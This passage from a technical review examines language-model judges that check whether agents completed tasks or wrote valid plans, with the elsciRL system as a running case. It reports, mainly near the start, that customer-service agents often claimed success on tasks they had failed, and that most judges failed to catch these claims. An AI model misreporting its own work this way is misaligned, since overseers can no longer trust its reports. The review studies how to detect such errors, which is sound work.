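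Three judges read lists of the agents' requests to these services and scored at most 0.54. But this test compared false successes with honest failures, so the agent had not completed its task in any of the 200 cases. A judge that correctly said so every time, with the same confidence, would score exactly 0.5. The classifiers reached 0.95 on the same contrast, which means they could predict whether a failed agent had reported success or failure, but anyone can find that in the agent's report.

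### Does a second party help?

In the telephone company's conversations, false successes made up only 3% of failures, compared with 45% to 48% for the airline and the shop. The simulated customer can act in the telephone tasks too, for example by changing a setting on the phone and seeing whether it works. This makes it hard for an agent to claim that it has fixed a connection when the customer can see that it's still down.

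This explanation is plausible, but there are only 15 such cases, all from one kind of business, and Advani presents it as a hypothesis. The search may also have missed claims to have repaired a phone, because some of its phrases concern refunds, orders and bookings. Missed claims probably don't explain the whole difference, though. Another 18% of the telephone failures had ambiguous messages, and even if all of these were false successes, the total would be about 21%, less than half the rate elsewhere.

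### Why the phone tasks were easier to judge

The phone judges' results are in percentages and the customer-service results are in AUROC, but it is possible to compare them. Suppose a judge gives only a yes or no, rejects a share a of the unfinished tasks and accepts a share b of the finished ones. For a random pair, it ranks the two correctly with probability ab and ties them with probability a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b. Counting ties as half gives

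AUROC = ab + ½ [ a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b ] = (a + b) / 2

This is the average of the judge's success rates on the two kinds of attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 0.79 and 0.87 in the phone test, depending on the method, but never above 0.64 on customer service, so neither the measure nor the choice of model explains the difference.

One reason is that the customer-service test contains only hard cases. Advani's main test leaves out honest failures, in which the agent says it couldn't do what the customer wanted. The judges found those much more suspicious than false successes, so including them would have raised the scores. The phone test includes every kind of failure, including those in which the agent got lost or ran out of time.

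The evidence is also different. A phone task usually leaves a visible result, such as a new folder or a changed setting. A customer-service judge sees what the agent did and what the system replied but can't look up the booking, so it has to work out whether a series of changes adds up to the right final state. This doesn't explain everything, because a judge that has the list of expected actions could compare it with what the agent did. Advani shortened the system's replies to 300 characters when preparing the conversations for the classifiers. If the judges received the same shortened text, some of the decisive details may have been missing.

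For elsciRL, missing evidence is a more relevant problem than misleading messages from the agent. Its agent learns from a table of numbers and doesn't write confident messages that could sway the validator. But the validator depends on a description that may leave out the fact needed to judge whether the task is complete.

### Judges that look for themselves

A language model judging whether a task is complete could collect more evidence when it has too little. *ProRe* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that has to take two photos. The screenshots may show the camera but not whether any photos were saved. In the *ProRe* system, one language model works out what should be true if the task was completed and writes a small task to check it, such as finding the new photos. A second agent opens the gallery and reports what is there. The first model then compares this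 report with the record of the original attempt.

Checking whether a task is done is often easier than doing it. On one phone benchmark, an agent completed 67% of these small tasks in about 6 moves each, compared with 54% of the original tasks in about 15 moves each.

ProRe agreed with the benchmarks' ground-truth checkers 93.7% of the time, compared with 88.4% for the best judge that only read the record. Adding the parts of the system one by one reduced false acceptances from 7.7% of all attempts to 2.6%. These percentages would fit a set of 116 attempts, in which false acceptances would have fallen from nine to three. Looking at the app without the other improvements reduced false acceptances just as much, but it more than doubled false rejections, from 3.4% to 7.9%. An inspector can wrongly conclude that nothing happened if it looks in the wrong place.

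Cui and colleagues built a judge called VAGEN that searches for evidence in stages. It starts with the last screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. If these aren't enough to reach a verdict, it looks at earlier screenshots, and as a last resort it runs commands or clicks through the programs itself. The next table compares it with other judges on 361 desktop tasks that people had labelled. All the judges used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

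| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the last screenshot only | 73.8% | 85.7% | 72.8% |
| Reads the actions and the last 15 screenshots | 84.7% | 87.7% | 89.5% |
| ProRe | 87.3% | 90.0% | 90.8% |
| VAGEN | 92.9% | 94.0% | 95.2% |

These figures imply that about two thirds of the attempts succeeded. On that basis, the judge that read 15 screenshots accepted roughly 24% of the failures, and VAGEN accepted about 11%. VAGEN's accuracy was similar with a much weaker agent, at 93.4%.

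The desktop test also supports the finding of Lù and colleagues that ground-truth checkers reject too many successes. When the benchmark's scripts, rather than people, supplied the labels, VAGEN's precision appeared to be only 79.2%. Most of its supposed false acceptances were successes that the scripts had missed.

Letting a judge inspect the outcome with tools helps more on some tasks than on others. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as judges of 516 attempts at web searches, file and database work, and office documents. Tools raised the F1 score of GPT-5-mini from 59.0 to 72.4 and that of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 64.5 to 77.3. The gains were largest for presentations, at 31 and 25 points, but only 2 and 6 points for databases.

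Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, higher than GPT-5-mini with them, which contradicts Shi and colleagues' claim that their judges with tools consistently beat the best models without them. A stronger model can make up for some missing evidence. The scores are also less impressive than they look, because a judge that accepted every attempt would have an F1 score of about 67 if half of the attempts were successful, as the design of much of the test suggests.

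Inspecting the environment with ProRe costs about six cents per task, which would add up over millions of attempts. The environment must also stay as the agent left it until the judge inspects it, and the judge must not change it during the inspection. Cui and colleagues limited VAGEN to read-only actions when they wanted it to check the same attempt several times.

A judge still needs the record of the attempt to check conditions about the route, such as avoiding the student in Classroom. VAGEN used both the record and the environment. Its accuracy, measured against the scripts, fell from 83.1% to 80.5% when it couldn't look back at earlier screenshots, and to 78.5% when it couldn't interact with the environment.

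## Does a second model catch errors that the first would miss?

A second model catches some of the first one's errors, but a separate call alone helps little. Using a second model as a judge helps more if it has a procedure for checking each action against the environment's rules, or is a different and capable model. Even then, two models make many of the same mistakes.

A "second model" can be the same model called again with a new prompt, the same model given another role and other information, such as a list of what each action requires, or a different model. The validator in the elsciRL experiments was probably the same model in another role.

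### How a shared misreading adds up

Suppose a user tells the frozen-lake agent to "get past the first hole", but the planner misreads this and writes the step "stand next to the first hole". The search then returns square 4. A validator that also sees the user's words could catch the mistake, unless it misreads them in the same way.

Now take 100 wrong matches. A validator that wrongly accepts 20% of them, independently of how the planner went wrong, lets 20 through. If the validator shares the planner's misreading in half of the cases, it accepts all 50 of those and 20% of the other 50, which makes 60. In general, if m is the share of wrong matches that rest on a shared misreading and f is the false-acceptance rate on the rest, then

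overall false-acceptance rate = m + (1 − m)f

With these invented numbers, the share of wrong matches that the validator accepts triples from 20% to 60%. If only a fifth of all matches are right and the validator accepts 95% of those, the share of accepted matches that are right falls from 54% to 28%. A test on another model's mistakes would produce the 20% rate and miss the shared misreadings.

### GPT-4 checking its own plans

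Doubts about self-checking go back to an early experiment with GPT-4 in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023). GPT-4 wrote plans for 100 problems in Blocksworld, where a hand rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. A separate call to GPT-4 received the rules and judged each plan. If it rejected the plan, GPT-4 tried again, up to 15 times.

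The loop produced valid plans for 55 problems, compared with 40 when GPT-4 had one attempt and no check, and 88 when a ground-truth checker replaced the judge. GPT-4 accepted 54 of the 55 valid final plans, but also 38 of the 45 invalid ones. So 59% of the plans it accepted were valid, only slightly more than the 55% of all final plans that were valid.

Counting only the final plans makes GPT-4 look worse at spotting wrong plans than it was. The loop stopped at the first acceptance, so the final plans include every false acceptance but omit the plans GPT-4 rejected earlier. GPT-4 wrote an average of 3.48 plans per problem, so about 248 rejected plans are missing from the count. If all of those were invalid, GPT-4 accepted only 38 of 293 invalid plans, or 13%. The rate is higher if some of them were valid.

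Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, measured the error rates on fixed sets of candidates, again with GPT-4. They added the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, and graph colouring, in which the player colours the points of a network so that no two connected points match. Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with the names of the actions and conditions disguised.

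| Task | Solved at first attempt | Solved with GPT-4 as judge | Solved with a ground-truth checker | GPT-4's false acceptances | GPT-4's false rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 0.5% | 97.1% |

In two of the four tasks, GPT-4 rejected nearly every correct answer, and the loop then replaced good answers with worse ones. In graph colouring, only 17% of the colourings it accepted were correct, compared with 24% of all the candidates, so an accepted colouring was less likely to be correct than a candidate picked at random.

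In Blocksworld, however, the judge was useful, since 67% of the plans it accepted were valid, compared with 31% of all the candidates. But at least some of the candidates were probably constructed for the test, and GPT-4 may find its own mistakes harder to spot.

The loop also turns a moderate false-acceptance rate into a large problem. If GPT-4 never finds a valid plan for a hard problem, it keeps giving the judge invalid ones. With a false-acceptance rate of 18.6% and independent verdicts, the chance that the judge accepts at least one of 15 invalid plans is

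1 − (1 − 0.186)¹⁵ ≈ 0.95

The same thing can happen in elsciRL when the program has never collected the right state. A validator that accepts 20% of wrong matches has a 67% chance of accepting one of them within five rounds.

### Telling the judge how to check

Later work got much better results from self-checking. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as both planner and judge. For each action in the plan, the judge had to look up the action's requirements, check whether the current state met them, and write down the resulting state. If it found an error, the planner received the failed plan and the criticism and tried again, up to ten times.

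In Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, this raised the share of correct plans from 49.8% to 85.5%. Taking a majority vote of five verdicts raised it to 89.3%, close to the 91.5% that the planner reached with a ground-truth checker. GPT-4o also improved, from 42.8% to 64.2%, as did Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 68.0% to 89.5%, but the smaller Gemma 2 27B didn't improve on this task.

Bohnet and colleagues then tested the judge with parts of its prompt removed, using 1,000 problems with up to seven blocks. The first plans were correct 55% to 57% of the time. In the table, each row from the fourth on shows the results with one more part of the prompt removed.

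| What the judge receives | Correct plans at the end |
|---|---|
| Rules, procedure and eight worked examples; five verdicts | 84.6% |
| The same, with two verdicts | 84.5% |
| The same, with one verdict | 79.7% |
| No worked examples | 79.5% |
| No rules either | 74.4% |
| No three-step procedure either | 64.0% |
| No instruction to verify each action either | 57.5% |

A plain request to evaluate the plan (last row) gained almost nothing. A separate call to the same model helped only when the instructions made the model work through the plan. The three-step procedure accounted for about ten points, twice as much as the rules.

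The second row shows that calling the same judge again can also help. A tie counted as a rejection, so the loop accepted a plan only if both verdicts were positive. The second call improved the result by about five points. Some false acceptances must therefore have varied between calls, because a second verdict can't catch an error that the judge makes every time.

These results overturn the broad claim that a language model can't usefully check its own plans. They don't show that Valmeekam and colleagues measured GPT-4 wrongly, because the model, the planner's prompt and the judge's prompt were different. False acceptance was still the most common error. On the test problems with up to seven blocks, the self-checking loop reached 79.5%, compared with 92.7% for the loop with a ground-truth checker.

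Self-checking also helped less when the problems were written in ordinary English than in the formal planning language that most of the tests used. With prompts from the earlier studies and step-by-step reasoning, it raised the result from 39.2% to 65.0% in the formal language but only from 20.3% to 29.7% in English. The validator in elsciRL reads English. It would also have difficulty following the self-checking procedure, because a subgoal such as "get past the first hole" doesn't come with a list of requirements to look up.

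### One model in three roles

*Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning* tests one model in several roles. In its system, SGA-ACR, a planner proposes several plans for an agent in Crafter and gives a reason for each. A critic ranks the plans and suggests changes, and a refiner combines the plans and the criticism into a final plan of three subgoals. The planner, critic and refiner are all Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

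The planner gets a description of what the agent can see, facts about the nearby objects, and a map of which subgoals depend on which others. The critic also gets the requirements and effects of every subgoal in the proposed plans, so it can look up, for example, whether a sword requires a table. The results table gives agents' scores after a million moves.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Planner, critic and refiner | 17.6% |
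| Planner alone, with all the knowledge | 15.4% |
| Planner and critic, no refiner | 15.3% |
| Random choice among the planner's proposals | 14.0% |
| Planner and refiner, no critic | 13.9% |
| All three roles, no knowledge of the game | 13.1% |

Adding the critic and the refiner to a planner that already had all the knowledge raised the score by 2.2 points. All three roles shared the same weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), so this gain can't have come from different weights. Removing the knowledge lowered the score by 4.5 points, so knowledge of the game mattered more than the additional roles. A much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, had extracted that knowledge beforehand, so the system did benefit indirectly from a second set of weights.

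The version without a critic did worse than the planner alone. The refiner seems to have made plans worse when it had no critique to work from. These comparisons are rough, since the scores have standard deviations of 1.2 to 1.8 points. The scores also measure how well agents played, which is only indirect evidence of whether the critic's objections were correct.

The study separates the roles because, it argues, a single model that writes, judges and repairs its own plans amplifies its own biases. But all three roles use Qwen3-8B, so they still share those biases. Using a different model as the critic would show how much the shared biases matter, but the study doesn't test this.

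### Checking what people did

Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025), in *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, tested every pairing of four judge models with four planner models. The plans were action sequences recorded from people controlling a simulated robot in household tasks, such as making a sandwich. In each of up to five rounds, the judge marked actions as unnecessary or missing, and the planner revised the sequence. The researchers tested this on 100 recordings, containing 1,408 actions that they had labelled by hand.

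Here recall is the share of real errors that the judge flagged, and precision is the share of its flags that were right. An error the judge missed is a false acceptance. The ranges cover the four planners.

| Judge | Recall, one pass | Precision, one pass | Recall, full loop | Precision, full loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT o4-mini | 80% | 93% | 85–90% | 80–91% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 74% | 90% | 84–89% | 96–99% |
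| Llama 4 Scout | 74% | 85% | 75–81% | 89–93% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 100% | 62–68% | 98–100% |

The choice of validator mattered much more than the choice of planner. DeepSeek-R1 was almost always right when it objected, but it missed about a third of the errors with every planner. Ranking the validators by precision alone would put it first, even though it was the most likely to let a bad action through.

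Judges did about as well when the planner was the same model as when it was a different one. Hariharan and colleagues say that models generally perform best when paired with themselves, and three of the four judges did get their best F1 score that way, though by small margins. But people wrote the original plans, so the judge wasn't looking for its own mistakes in the first round, and the planner only applied the changes the judge had asked for. These results therefore don't show that a model can check itself safely.

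The judges also had trouble with actions whose purpose depended on other parts of the sequence. When a person picked up a second plate to set the table, one judge called it a repetition. Judges missed cases where someone picked up an object long before using it.

### Bringing in a different model

To find out whether a model judges its own answers worse than those of others, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic puzzles and general knowledge. They measured how much a judge's acceptance improves on having no judge:

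gain = precision − share of answers that are correct

A judge that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a gain of zero. Based on figures from Stechly and colleagues, GPT-4 has a gain of 36 points in Blocksworld and a loss of 7 points in graph colouring.

Models gained least from checking their own answers, more from checking those of related models, and most from checking those of unrelated ones. Models that solved the problems better were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their relatives. The more two models' written solutions resembled each other, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers. Older families such as Llama 3 did gain something from self-checking. Lu and colleagues suspect that newer reasoning models gain less because they already check themselves while answering. Qwen3 did so in 96% of its answers, judging by phrases such as "let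 me check".

The type of question also mattered. A finished Sudoku is easier to check than to solve, but checking a fact requires much the same knowledge as recalling it. Some judgments in elsciRL are probably more like checking a fact. If the planner has no information about where the holes are, another copy of it won't either, unless the description includes their locations.

Language models can also favour their own responses when they act as judges, which *Beyond the Surface* (2025) calls self-preference bias. On one benchmark, *UDA* (2025) found that models' ratings of their own answers ranged from 38% below to 90% above what other judges gave them. Switching to another judge would therefore remove a large bias in some cases and none in others. It is also unclear how far this applies to elsciRL, because the model may have written both the step and the description, but the similarity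 search matched them.

Whether a different judge helps also depends on how good it is. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check solutions to difficult mathematics problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 93% of its own correct solutions but only 85% of GPT-5's correct solutions, and it was worst at finding errors in its own work. Using the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge wouldn't have solved this, because it couldn't identify the errors in the stronger models' solutions.

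*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared all three ways of adding a reviewer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts and planted five errors in each, 150 in total. Moving Claude's review of its own work to a fresh session raised its average F1 score only from 27.1% to 28.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two fresh-session reviews by Claude together found 64 errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85.

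On the 29 documents where a comparison was possible, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. This weakens the evidence for using a different model, because GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored slightly below Claude's review of its own work in the same session.

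The scoring may also have been unfair to Claude. A program credited a review partly for sharing keywords with an answer key in Korean, but 20 of the 30 reviews in one of Claude's three runs were in English. Song acknowledges this and notes that the raw output of Claude's reviews no longer exists, so nobody can check them. The study supports trying a strong second model, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from that model being different from the first.

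### Why extra judges add less than expected

Judges tend to make the same mistakes, so a second one catches fewer of the first's errors than it would if their errors were independent. With independent errors, two judges that each accept 20% of wrong matches would both accept only 4% of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same wrong answer themselves, and that some judges greatly overestimate models from their own provider. Song cites an analysis of more than 350 models in which, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected from random wrong answers if there are four options.

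Let φ be the correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always err together. If both judges have the false-acceptance rate f, the chance that both accept a wrong match is

f² + φ f(1 − f)

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 in its main group of ten judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found 0.39 among its nine. If these values also held for false acceptances alone, two judges that each accept 20% of wrong matches would both accept about 7% or 10% of them, respectively. Requiring both judges to accept a match would therefore still usefully reduce false acceptances, but it would also reject more right matches.

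Adding further judges helps less and less. A common formula converts k correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

equivalent number = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and the nine to about 2.2. With a correlation of 0.39, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most 2.6 independent judges. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such case. A unanimous verdict is therefore much weaker evidence than the number of judges suggests.

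An average correlation can also hide errors that every judge makes. In the earlier example, 50 of the 100 wrong matches came from a misreading that the planner and the validator shared. Adding another validator with the same misreading would reduce the number accepted from 60 to 52, if its other errors were independent. More validators of that kind could not bring the number below 50.

Different models may share errors because their input is ambiguous or wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of judge built for grading. It couldn't determine the cause, but possibilities include shared training and conventions missing from the grading instructions.

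This is a serious limitation for elsciRL, because a different model would still read the same stored descriptions, including their mistakes. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) argues that a judge should grade signals recorded by external systems instead of the agent's account of what it did. elsciRL could similarly show the validator the numeric state and a map along with the description. Even another call to the same model could then catch errors that a different model would miss if it read only the description.

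## When does revising an instruction improve it, and when does it harm it?

Revision usually improves an instruction when the model learns what was wrong with it. Simply asking the model to try again helps much less, and revising a good instruction can make it worse. Revision is riskiest when no available state fits the instruction, because the loop of checking and revising can then find a match only by making an error or by changing what the instruction means.

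A model can revise an instruction's wording, its content, or the plan it belongs to. Suppose a plan consists of "grab the key" and "open the door". Replacing "grab" with "pick up", because the environment uses that phrase, changes only the wording. Replacing "grab the key" with "stand next to the key" changes the content, since the agent no longer has to hold the key. Adding "go to the door" between the two steps changes the plan. In elsciRL, reflection should change only the wording, but the published procedure does not prevent it from changing the content too.

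### Two early methods

In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one language model wrote an answer, criticised it and rewrote it, for up to four rounds. The model also saw its earlier versions and criticisms. Scores rose by about 20 points on average across seven tasks, but some of these scores are preference rates. For example, GPT-4's gain of 49 points in writing dialogue means evaluators preferred the revised reply about 75% of the time and the original about 25%.

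The method worked well when the model could find the fault by rereading its answer. When the task was to write a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts, revision raised GPT-4's score from 15% to 45%, since a missing concept is easy to spot. In mathematics the gain was at most 0.2 points. ChatGPT responded "everything looks good" to 94% of its own answers, although only 75% of its first answers were right, so it must have approved at least three quarters of the wrong ones. The gain in mathematics rose to more than 5 points when an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong.

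Madaan and colleagues also varied the feedback. When asked to make programs faster, ChatGPT succeeded with 23.9% at the first attempt and 24.8% after revising without criticism. The success rate rose to 26.0% with generic criticism, such as "improve the efficiency of the code", and to 27.5% with specific criticism, such as pointing out a repeated calculation. These differences are small, but specific criticism also worked best in the other two tasks they tested this way.

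*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) gave the model a record of its failed attempt and a signal that it had failed. The model wrote a short lesson that it could read during its next attempt. In a text-based simulation of household tasks, an agent with these lessons completed 130 of 134 tasks. After 12 rounds of retries, its success rate was 22 percentage points higher than an agent that retried without them. A common mistake was to act as if holding an object that the agent had never picked up, and the lessons eliminated almost all such failures.

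In a separate test on 100 questions, showing the model its last attempt and having it write a lesson raised its score by 8 points more than showing it the attempt alone. Models that retried without either never solved a question they had failed the first time. But a program graded every answer against the correct one, so the models revised only wrong answers. In elsciRL, by contrast, the signal to revise comes from a validator that can reject a good match.

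In elsciRL's reflection step, the model learns how the environment describes its states, which helps when a step in the instruction uses the wrong words. The model doesn't learn which states the program has collected, or whether any of them fulfils that step.

### Feedback from an agent in training

An agent's behaviour can provide information that no language model has at the start. In *AdaRefiner* (Zhang and Lu, 2023), a small language model reads the situation in the game Crafter, the agent's recent actions and a score for how closely the agent has followed its last subgoals. The score is the cosine similarity between those subgoals and the agent's behaviour. The small model then writes a summary and advice for GPT-4, which chooses the next subgoals. This changes the content of the guidance as well as its wording.

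Zhang and Lu removed parts of the system to see how much each contributed.

| Version | Crafter score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 28.2% |
| Similarity score reduced to yes or no | 18.7% |
| No similarity score | 13.4% |
| Similarity score, but no small model | 9.6% |
| GPT-4 in both roles, with no reinforcement learning | 7.5% |

The full system did much better than the version with a yes-or-no score, probably because a graded score also shows how far the agent was from following the advice. A plain rejection from elsciRL's validator lacks that detail. The last row is weaker evidence about feedback, because that version had no learning agent.

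As in elsciRL's search, high similarity doesn't show that a subgoal is complete. GPT-4 could raise the similarity score by suggesting things the agent already does. Zhang and Lu report that this score rose during training, but better-trained agents and easier subgoals would both raise it. The Crafter scores don't have this problem because the game's own code records achievements.

AdaRefiner's lead over ordinary reinforcement learning is less certain. Zhang and Lu report scores of 15.8% for their system and 4.6% for PPO, a standard algorithm, after a million moves. *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning* reports 14.3% for AdaRefiner with a smaller language model, and 14.9% for PPO with a different neural network and no language model. Much of the original lead may therefore have come from a weak baseline.

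Volovikova, Sorokin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning*, revise the planner. In their system, SuperIgor, a language model writes several plans for each instruction in a version of Crafter, using a shared list of subtasks. The agent trains on these plans and earns a reward only for completing the whole instruction. It decides when to move to the next step, so the method needs no judge for individual steps.

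After training, the program runs each plan many times and records how often the agent succeeds. It then uses pairs of better and worse plans to retrain the planner. For an instruction q with a better plan x⁺ and a worse plan x⁻, the retraining minimises

loss = −log σ( β [ log π(x⁺ | q) − log π(x⁻ | q) ] )

Here π is the probability that the planner gives to a plan, β controls the strength of the adjustment, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the better plan becomes more likely relative to the worse one. The program then ranks the existing plans by their new probabilities and keeps the best for the next cycle without rewording them.

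The next table compares success rates after the same amount of agent training.

| Version | Training instructions | New combinations of goals |
|---|---|---|
| Same plans throughout | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Low-scoring plans removed | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Planner retrained on the agent's results | 0.36 | 0.17 |

Removing bad plans helped only with familiar instructions, while retraining the planner also helped with new ones. These figures have no error ranges. Elsewhere, Volovikova and colleagues report 0.21 for what appears to be the same system and the same type of training instruction, so comparing numbers within a table is safer than comparing them between tables.

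In a separate test on simple instructions, the success rate rose from 0.35 to 0.45 between the first and second cycles with retraining, and from 0.34 to 0.39 without it, so about half of the rise would probably have happened without the feedback. Feedback could also do harm. When the planner hadn't first learned to reproduce the original plans, success fell from 0.25 to 0.13 in the second cycle.

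Feedback from the agent's success rate arrives late, because the agent trains for 2.5 billion moves in each cycle. It is also hard to interpret. Volovikova and colleagues acknowledge that a low rate may come from a bad plan or from an agent that hasn't learned enough to follow a good one. elsciRL revises its steps before training begins, so it avoids the delay but has no results from the agent to guide the revisions.

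### How a step can lose its meaning

Rewriting a step to resemble the available descriptions can improve the match but change the step's meaning, as the classroom example showed. In the following invented example, the planner writes "player unlocks door", but the agent never unlocked the door while the program was collecting states. The closest description is "player next to locked door". The scores again use word counts, and the penalty for a rejection is assumed to be too small to change which state is selected.

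| Round | Wording | Similarity to "player next to locked door" | Does the state complete this wording? | Does it complete the original step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | player unlocks door | 0.52 | No | No |
| 2 | player next to unlocked door | 0.80 | No | No |
| 3 | player next to door | 0.89 | Yes | No |

The first rewrite reasonably turns an action into a state. The second drops "unlocked", and the state then fits. A validator that reads only the latest wording would be right in all three rounds, yet the agent would earn a bonus for walking up to a locked door. Reaching the door might still help the agent toward the goal, but nothing would reward it for unlocking the door.

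The loop makes this kind of drift more likely when the right state is missing. An accurate validator will reject every faithful wording, so it can accept only wordings that change the meaning. A higher similarity score is therefore poor evidence that a revision has improved a step. Osborne and colleagues didn't publish the rewritten steps, so it is unknown how often this happens in elsciRL.

### Revising what was already right

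A model may change a good plan simply because the program has prompted it for a revision. SGA-ACR, the system with a planner, a critic and a refiner, guards against this by skipping the refiner when the critic's output indicates that the best plan needs no changes. Agents scored 17.6% with this safeguard and 16.7% when the refiner revised every plan. The standard deviations were 1.2 and 1.1 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

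In one of two published cases, the best plan was to place a table, collect stone and make a stone pickaxe. The pickaxe requires a table, and the critic rated every step feasible. The refiner then replaced the plan with "collect stone, place furnace, make stone pickaxe", which the critic had just rated infeasible because it left out the table. The refiner's published prompt includes an instruction to keep the best plan if no change is necessary. If this version used the same prompt, the instruction did not prevent the error.

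The critic can also fail to flag a bad plan. In another example, which the study presents as a success, the critic ranked a plan first and marked it as needing no modification, even though it wrote that two of the three steps needed a table the agent hadn't placed.

Whether revision helps on balance depends on the quality of the first versions. Let q be the share of steps that are right at first, h the chance that revision repairs a wrong one, and d the chance that it damages a right one. If the model revises every step, then

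share right afterwards = q(1 − d) + (1 − q)h

Suppose revision repairs 30% of wrong steps and damages 10% of right ones. A planner that gets 40% of its steps right would improve to 54%, but one that gets 80% right would fall to 78%. Routine revision is therefore more likely to lower the accuracy of a planner that is usually right.

A judge can reduce the damage by choosing which steps to revise. If it accepts right steps at rate t and wrong ones at rate f, and the model revises only what it rejects, the share becomes

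q[1 − (1 − t)d] + (1 − q)(1 − f)h

With t at 95% and f at 20%, the share rises from 80% to 84%. But a judge that rejects nearly all right answers, as GPT-4 did in graph colouring, would provide almost no protection.

Another approach is to tell the model that there may be nothing to fix. *Hierarchical in-Context Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight Modular Reflections for Planning* (Sun, Huang and Pompili, 2024) does this when a model reviews an attempt that may have succeeded. It also asks separately about the agent's actions towards each subgoal and about the choice of subgoals. Separating these questions could keep a model from rewriting a sound plan just because the agent carried it out badly.

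In *Devil's Advocate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a web-browsing agent revises its plan only when it has run out of alternative actions. It lists these alternatives before acting and can go back and try them if its first action fails. The agent needed 45% fewer attempts and plan revisions and completed 23.5% of tasks, 3.5 points more than earlier methods that also worked without examples. It also checks the original task separately from the current step, so completing a badly chosen step doesn't count as completing the task.

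### More rounds, more chances to be wrong

As in the loop where GPT-4 judged its own plans, each revision is another chance for a false acceptance if no collected state fulfils the step. The general formula for k independent rounds, each with a false-acceptance rate of f, is

chance of a false acceptance within k rounds = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

| False-acceptance rate per round | 1 round | 3 rounds | 5 rounds | 10 rounds |
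|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% |
| 20% | 20% | 49% | 67% | 89% |

To keep the chance below 25% over five rounds, a validator's false-acceptance rate would have to be under about 5.6%.

Early false acceptances also matter when the right state is available but ranks low. If it comes up in the fifth round, the validator must first reject four wrong candidates. If the validator accepts each wrong candidate 20% of the time and the right state 95% of the time, the loop accepts the right state with probability 0.8⁴ × 0.95, or about 39%.

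Real verdicts are unlikely to be independent, because the same model judges similar candidates in each round. If it always repeated its first verdict, the chance of a false acceptance would stay at 20% however many rounds there were. A less extreme case is a validator that accepts wrong candidates 40% of the time for half of the steps and never for the other half. Its average rate in the first round is still 20%, but over five rounds the chance is

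½ × (1 − 0.6⁵) ≈ 0.46

This kind of dependence makes repetition less dangerous than the formula suggests. Drift has the opposite effect, because each rewrite may make a wrong state look more acceptable. Suppose the chance of accepting a state that doesn't fulfil the original step is 10% in the first round and, after each rejection, rises to 15%, 20%, 25% and then 30%. The chance over five rounds is then

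1 − (0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.7) ≈ 0.68

At a constant 10%, it would be 41%. Testing the validator on the planner's original wording would reveal only the 10% rate, not the increase.

### When no state fits

The simplest protection against drift is to keep the original wording for a final check. After the validator accepts a match, a new call would compare the state with the planner's first version of the step and with the user's sentence. In the door example, this call should reject "player next to locked door" as a match for "player unlocks door".

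The final check would reduce the 67% chance of a false acceptance to about 13% if it had the same 20% false-acceptance rate, made independent errors and ended the loop when it rejected a match. Two calls to the same model will probably share some errors, so the real improvement would be smaller. The final check would also reject some good matches. If each check accepted 95% of good matches, about 90% would pass both.

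Limiting revision to a few rounds also helps, and may sacrifice little improvement. In the programming task of Madaan and colleagues, the average score rose from 22.0 to 27.0 after one round, then to 27.9 and 28.8, so most of the gain came in the first round. In elsciRL, a low limit would also need a fairly large penalty for rejected matches.

If the validator has rejected every candidate by the loop's last round, the program should report that it found no matching state instead of offering the least bad candidate. The user could then rephrase the request, or the program could explore further.

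## What does a wrong verdict do to the agent being trained?

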